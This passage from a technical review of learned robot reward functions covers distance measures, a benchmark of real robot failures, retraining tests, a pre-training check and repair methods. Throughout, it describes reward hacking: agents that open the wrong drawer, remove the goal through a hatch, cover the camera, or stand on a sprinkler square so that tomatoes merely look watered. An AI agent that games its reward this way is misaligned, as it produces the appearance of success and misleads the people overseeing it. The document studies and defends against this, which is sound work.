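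Outside benchmarks, engineers rarely have a true reward to compare a learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and placing more trust in those that form a large cluster, since different methods have arrived at similar results. That argument is weak if all the methods used the same recordings, because they could all have learned the absence rule and would then form a tight cluster.

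### Distances that depend on the environment

EPIC ignores how the environment responds to actions, so its random pairs of states can include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because they are so unlike its training data. The paper proposes another measure, DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics.

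Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures with stronger guarantees. One of them starts from a fixed policy, such as random action, and lets V(s) be the return that this policy can expect from state s. It replaces the reward for each action with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

which is how much better or worse the action is than the fixed policy's average. It then scales both rewards to the same overall size and measures how far apart they are.

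In a small example, the robot makes one choice and the episode ends. It can reach the block, press the hatch button or wait. The true rewards for these actions are 1, 0 and 0, and the absence rule gives 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting each list's average gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). After both lists are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is 1, whereas a reward and its negation are 2 apart. If the room has no button, both lists are (1/2, −1/2) before scaling and the distance is 0. The measure therefore reveals the problem only if engineers include the hatch in the environment they test.

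A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. More generally, if the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d

where J is the true return, J_max and J_min are its highest and lowest possible values, d is the distance and U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some such pair of policies has a large loss. EPIC has neither guarantee. Its own bound depends on the size of the reward's numbers, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return.

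Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Each measure was correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, at 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure.

Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, the estimated distance from the true reward was 1.706 for the negated reward, which should be the farthest, 1.378 for a random reward, and 1.257 for a reward with an extra, less valuable target. But the estimate was also about 0.9 for a shaped version of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. The researchers think this happened because random errors in the estimate can only add to the distance. An engineer using such an estimate would need a shaped copy of the trusted reward as a baseline, because 0.9 alone looks like a serious difference.

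### A benchmark of real robot failures

People can also label recordings of real attempts and check a reward model against the labels. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey from November 2026, introduced one such benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. The labels record when the robot meets or loses each condition of the task, and whether the camera shows enough to judge it.

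The benchmark has four suites of contrasting examples, which differ in how closely they relate to reversal.

| Suite | Contrast | Bearing on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | A motion that works and a similar one that has no effect | Tests for credit when the goal is untouched |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The right object, place or order and a wrong one | Little, since the fault is usually a wrong target |
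| Persistence/Reversal | An achievement that lasts and one the robot later undoes | Tests whether the score falls when success is lost |
| Visibility | A sufficient camera view and a reduced one | Tests how the score responds to hidden evidence |

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and a model that chooses between fixed answers. They measured false credit on 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites. A failed attempt received false credit if its final score was at least the median for completed attempts at the same task. The false-credit rate was 3 per cent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 per cent for Robometer, but 50 per cent for VLAC-Cut and 72 per cent for VLAC-8B. A reward with a low rate can still be unsafe to optimise, since wrong-drawer failures increased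 when Luo and colleagues trained robots on Robometer.

The labelled score falls at 1,702 moments in the videos, but only 66 of those falls, from seven attempts, follow the loss of something the robot had achieved. RoboReward detected none of the 66, VLAC-Cut 15 per cent, Robometer 55 per cent and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model 68 per cent. The last figure overstates that model's ability to detect losses, because the model predicted a fall at about a third of all the scored moments. With so few attempts, the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

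Hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55 to 99 per cent of cases when they compared pairs of moments from these videos, partly because the prompt allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it. When the models scored a whole video at once, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is a more sensible response to an uninformative view.

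None of the evaluators had an output for reporting that the decisive view was missing, so a low score could mean either that the robot had failed or that it had succeeded out of the camera's view. For the bottle opener in the drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. One Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model gave a higher final score from the wrist camera than from the front camera. That result would justify testing the model on the removed and covered versions of the scene, though it does not prove that the model has an absence-based reward.

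Some standard tests of robot rewards are so easy that they cannot expose any of these faults. A common one checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos. A control that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time got a perfect 1.000. On another measure, which gives equal weight to detecting rises and falls, a baseline that always predicted a rise beat nine of the 18 specialised models tested on single views.

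The reward models were better at ranking finished attempts. Every attempt in the tenth that Robometer scored highest was fully complete, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. An engineer could reasonably use such a model to pick good recordings for training, even if its moment-by-moment scores are too unreliable to train an agent on.

None of the four suites removes the goal on purpose. Every failure happened while a policy was controlling a robot, and the Visibility suite uses different camera angles but doesn't cover a lens. The closest case is an accident in which a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the shelf off the table. The labelled score dropped to 0. The researchers plotted scores from nine evaluators. Five of the scores dropped to 0.05 or below, one stayed near 0.5, and two ended higher than before the shelf fell.

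## Testing the reward on an agent's own behaviour

Edited scenes and recordings test a reward function on inputs that engineers chose in advance. During training, the agent produces its own inputs and learns to produce the ones that score highest, including any that do so by mistake. Errors that cancel out across a test set can therefore still mislead the agent.

Suppose 1,000 strategies all have the same true return, and the learned return of each is off by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a random sample of strategies, the average error will be close to 0. But training favours the strategy with the highest learned return, whose error is about +3.2 on average. With only 10 strategies, that error would be about +1.5, so searching more strategies tends to select a larger error. Fluri and colleagues proved a related result in 2025, that low error on the training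 data does not guarantee a good policy after optimisation.

### Retraining from scratch

A learned reward can look better than it is because people judge it by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues call this agent the sampler, since it supplies the recordings that people compare. To test the reward separately, they froze it, trained a new agent on it from random starting weights, and measured both agents by their true return. Ibarz and colleagues had run the same test on Atari games, but only as a small part of their study.

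The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earns true reward for forward speed and loses some for effort. The researchers learned each reward from 2,000 simulated votes on 50-step clips. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

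Samplers with more training ran better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards ran worse. The number of votes was the same throughout, so the researchers looked at the clips. Most clips showed good running when the sampler had trained for 8 million steps, but they ranged more evenly from bad to good when it had trained for 1 million. The researchers suggest that a reward fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out running badly. The sampler probably avoided this problem because its early rewards came from clips of its own early attempts.

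In the two-room gridworld described earlier, some new agents left the room where they were supposed to stay. Averaging the rewards of five networks stopped this, and in 20 runs every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. One network can give a mistakenly high reward to an unfamiliar square, but the other four are unlikely to make the same mistake. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the difference. Averaging would not correct an absence-based reward if all five networks had learned it from the same recordings.

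Retraining does not always fail. In a smaller gridworld, new agents did slightly better than their samplers no matter how long the samplers had trained, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple and their remedies may not work at a larger scale.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations have the same weakness. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that these rewards consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Older methods trained an agent fully on each version of the reward. Newer ones save time by training it only a little before the reward changes again, so the final reward is never tested on an untrained agent. Ensembles, random resets of the agent during training and a more stable training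 objective all helped.

A retraining test also needs enough runs. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment with a frozen reward model in which, in a single run, the agent's predicted return rose far above any true return it could have achieved, while its true performance collapsed. If one run in ten fails like this, five runs have only a 41 per cent chance of including a failure, and 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance.

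### Two checks that a faulty reward passed

Even when retraining succeeds on average, a particular failure may go unnoticed. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot on Robometer's scores to open the middle drawer, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose by similar amounts, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the rise in failures.

The engineer would probably also have approved the reward model beforehand. A common measure of such a model is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Luo and colleagues calculated it for two starting policies, one trained only on demonstrations and the other also trained on learned rewards.

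| Successes compared with | First starting policy | Second policy and those trained from it |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 0.850 | 0.813 |
| Wrong-drawer failures | 0.539 | 0.372 |
| Other failures | 0.914 | 0.959 |

The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. The first policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and only 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer:

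0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer was good at detecting when a robot had achieved nothing, which was the case in most failures. It could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, and with the second policy it tended to score the wrong one higher.

The researchers found the reason by changing the instruction and scoring the same videos again. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all the scores dropped to almost nothing. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named.

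A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect on training. Success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain these results with the formula for a fully trained policy under a KL penalty, the same one that explained GPT-2's output after the sign error. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces attempt τ, r(τ) the attempt's score and λ the strength of the penalty. The trained policy then produces the attempt with a probability proportional to

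π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/λ).

To find the new share of an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up these quantities over all attempts with that outcome and divide by the total over all attempts. If p₀(c) is the outcome's starting share, this gives

p(c) = p₀(c) × (mean of exp(r/λ) for outcome c) / (mean of exp(r/λ) for all attempts).

A large λ means that training changes the policy only slightly. In that case exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the formula becomes

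p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/λ]

where r̄_c is the mean score of outcome c and r̄ is the mean score of all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, even if successes score higher still.

The next table applies the exact formula to the first starting policy with λ = 0.5. It assumes for simplicity that every attempt gets the mean score for its outcome.

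| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Both high-scoring outcomes become more common as the low-scoring failures become rarer. Luo and colleagues used the actual scores to predict that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2.

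With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and success can fall. The researchers showed this in a restricted experiment. The robot's policy turns random noise into movements, so they kept the policy fixed, prepared 24 noise sequences and trained only the choice among them. These results come from one run, with 64 test attempts for each way of choosing.

| How the sequence was chosen | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | Mean Robometer score |
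|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 8 | 0.30 |
| By training on task completion | 54 | 1 | 0.62 |
| By training on Robometer | 4 | 54 | 0.79 |

Robometer scored the policy that opened the wrong drawer much higher than the one that did the task. Four more runs on the drawer task showed the same pattern. This result is closer to a reversed reward than that of the main experiment, in which success rose, but in both cases the robot left its goal in place.

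### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so engineers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps.

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks. The studies used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator's records or by watching the videos.
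3. Score each attempt with the learned reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the mean of all attempts. The second task needed a different comparison. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a similar red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so more decoy stacks meant fewer target stacks.

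Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. As the researchers predicted, training favoured the decoy when it stood in that position, and decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. When they swapped the cubes, training on the same reward model eliminated decoy stacks.

The table shows all nine studies. In the re-rendered versions, which belong to a repair discussed below, Robometer scored altered images of each attempt.

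| Study | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing attempts | Flagged? | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% to 16% |
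| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, training with red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% to 0% |

The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome in every study the check flagged, and in none of the others. These failures rose slightly in the re-rendered drawer study, but they rose just as much under the true outcome.

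This is a good record, but it covers only two tasks, and the result depends on choosing the right comparison. In the two stacking studies with ordinary Robometer scores and no flag, decoy stacks scored above the mean of all attempts (0.34 in one study and 0.30 in the other), so the drawer version of the check would have raised a false alarm in both. An engineer has to understand how the starting policy makes its choices before trusting the fourth step.

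### Checking for removal

The same check could test for removal if engineers added "goal removed" to the list of outcomes. Suppose the robot in the green block room makes 500 attempts. It reaches the block in 100, presses the hatch button in five and does neither in 395. Under the absence rule, reaching the block earns 0.86, pressing the button earns about 58 and doing neither earns 0. The mean is

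(100 × 0.86 + 5 × 58) / 500 ≈ 0.75.

Pressing the button scores far above the mean, so the check flags the reward. Reaching the block also scores slightly above the mean, so the rule predicts that success will rise at first. But the mean rises as the robot presses the button more often. Once button presses exceed about 1.2 per cent of attempts, with success still near 20 per cent, reaching the block falls below the mean and becomes less common. Early improvement would therefore not be a reason to trust the reward.

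The check cannot give a mean score to an outcome that never occurs. Like a short trial run, it can miss a rare button press, and if the starting policy never presses the button, more attempts will not help. The formula has the same limitation because it can only change the shares of behaviour that the starting policy already produces. Luo and colleagues therefore call the formula a first-order description of full training, which can also create new behaviour.

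An engineer can partly fill the gap by steering the robot to the button and scoring the result, much as the edited scenes did for single images. If the scripted attempt scores higher than the policy's own attempts do on average, the reward will favour removal as soon as the robot discovers it. The test does not predict whether the robot will discover it.

### Training an agent where removal is possible

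The direct test is to train a new agent where it can remove the goal and see what it learns to do. For an absence-based reward, this means building the board that Michaud and colleagues imagined, which has an object that destroys the goal. The reward should be learned from recordings without that object and stay frozen while the agent trains.

Several rewards are needed for comparison.

| Reward used for training | What it would establish |
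|---|---|
| The true reward | Whether an agent can learn the task on this board |
| The frozen learned reward | Whether the reward under test leads to removal |
| A handwritten absence rule | Whether training can discover removal when removal certainly pays |
| The learned reward, refitted with labelled removals | Whether the missing examples caused the fault |

The board also needs a control. A new object adds pixels that the reward network has never seen, and these could attract an agent by raising the network's output. Some agents should train with an object that looks the same but does nothing. If they go to it as often as other agents go to the board, they are attracted by how the object looks rather than by the goal's disappearance.

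The earlier arithmetic gives more specific predictions. With the goal 6 steps away and a limit of 10 steps, an object 3 steps away should attract the agent whether or not success ends the episode, but an object 9 steps away should attract it only if success does end the episode. Agents that followed this pattern would be much stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than agents that merely performed badly.

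The simulator should record how often the agent reaches the goal, how often it removes the goal and what true return it earns. It should also count how often the agent touches the object during training, because an agent that never touches it has not tested the reward. On a small board, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best policy directly, as McKinney and colleagues did in their gridworlds. They can then compare the highest learned return from removing the goal with the highest from reaching it, the comparison that defines reversal.

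In larger environments, chance differences between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the reward. Luo and colleagues gave every reward the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of training steps, repeated the training, and reported the final policy instead of the best one along the way. Suppose removal is more common in every run with the learned reward than in any run with the true reward. With three runs per reward, the probability of a separation that complete arising by chance, in either direction, is 1 in 10. With five, it is 1 in 126. The test should also include several separately trained reward networks, since each might learn a different rule from the same recordings.

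### Scoring a re-rendered scene

Once a test has exposed a fault, engineers can change the images that the reward model receives, correct its output or change how the agent uses it. Luo and colleagues changed the images. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer got no credit for it, because the new images showed that drawer as it was at the start.

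On the stacking task where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, training on the re-rendered scores eliminated them and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. The physical robot trained on the re-rendered scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after training on the ordinary scores.

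Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced the successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would also leave the hatch problem unsolved. The green block is the named object, so it would stay under the floor while the hatch returned to its closed position. The new image would still contain no green, and the absence rule would still give 1. If the agent instead covered the camera with a cloth, the reset would uncover the lens and bring the block back into view, because the cloth is an unnamed object.

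### Correcting the reward with votes

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) keeps the original reward and learns a correction to add to it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the current reward and collect votes comparing its attempts with those of a reference policy. They fit the correction to the votes, retrain the agent and repeat. The votes therefore cover behaviour that the current reward favours, which a fixed data set may not contain.

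When a voter disagrees with the reward's ranking of two attempts, there are two ways to correct the reward. Suppose the voter prefers an attempt that reaches the green block, with a learned return of 0.86, to one that presses the button, with a learned return of 58. The correction could add more than 57 to the first return or subtract more than 57 from the second. PBRR favours subtraction, because a large bonus would keep the agent close to whatever the reference policy did. It also discourages changes to the reward where the votes already agree with it.

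The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks with faulty handwritten rewards: pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment, road traffic and a gridworld with tomatoes to water. The gridworld has a sprinkler square that makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. An agent trained on the original reward goes to that square and stays there, so it is rewarded for making the tomatoes look watered instead of watering them. The reference policy watered only three of the nine tomatoes.

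After two rounds of votes, or 722 votes in the gridworld, PBRR's repaired rewards produced much better agents than the other methods on every task except traffic, where PBRR matched the best of them. One of the other methods learned a reward from votes alone. After 1,800 votes in the gridworld, it had learned to reward the agent for standing on a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one square instead of watering the rest.

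New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did well in the three larger tasks. But in the insulin task, performance got worse when training continued much longer than it had during the repair, apparently because the agents found errors in the reward that the votes never covered.

PBRR also failed in the gridworld when the original reward was a random network with no information about the task, and it did worse when the researchers made the votes much noisier. It can also stop too early, because once the votes agree with the reward's ranking of the agent and the reference policy, it does little to find a policy better than both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the agent will by then be at least as good as the reference policy, assuming the votes are free of error and cover every pair of attempts.

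The experiments repaired handwritten rewards, but the method could also be applied to a learned one because it uses only the reward's output. All the votes were simulated from the true reward, so the sprinkler in the tomato gridworld never fooled the voter. A person who saw only the apparently watered tomatoes might vote for the wrong attempt. The votes also depend on the reference policy. If it never reaches the green block, its true return is 0, the same as for pressing the button, so votes based on the true reward would be random.

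### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design leaves the reward as it is and changes what the agent concludes from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the assumption that a designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. If r̃ is the chosen reward and r* the true one, they assume that

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × J*(r̃))

where J*(r̃) is the true return of an agent that follows r̃ in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. Candidates that would approve of the same training behaviour remain about equally plausible, however much they disagree about situations that the training environment never contained.

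The green block shows how this could help. The earlier formula wD + (1 − w)A fits the recordings equally well for every w, so suppose the agent considers three values equally likely.

| Action | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the block | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Press the button | 58 | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

An agent that knows its reward is uncertain still presses the button if it maximises the average, but drives to the block if it maximises the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their method with worst-case planning.

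They tested it in Lavaland, where the training map had no lava and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In one version, the reward was learned by linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares. An agent that took this reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious agent mostly avoided it. Both agents did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three familiar types. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious agent had a harder inference to make, because it had to find linear rewards that explained behaviour planned on squares the classifier had already sorted.

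Another version is closer to the absence problem. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on the test map lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal agent went to the lava, while the cautious agent went to the target that both sensors detected. A cautious robot would similarly prefer an outcome in which the block is gone and the task is also done.

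A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The researchers give the example of an unexpected pot of gold. The worst-case comparison also depends on where each candidate reward has its zero, so engineers have to choose a common reference point, such as the average behaviour in training. The researchers tested the method only with linear rewards in small worlds. The method has to solve many planning problems to work out which candidates are plausible, and it cannot help if no candidate is close to the true reward.

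Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the remaining uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. In the green block room, the candidates differ only in the reward they give when the block falls through the hatch, so the designer could choose between them by saying what that reward should be.
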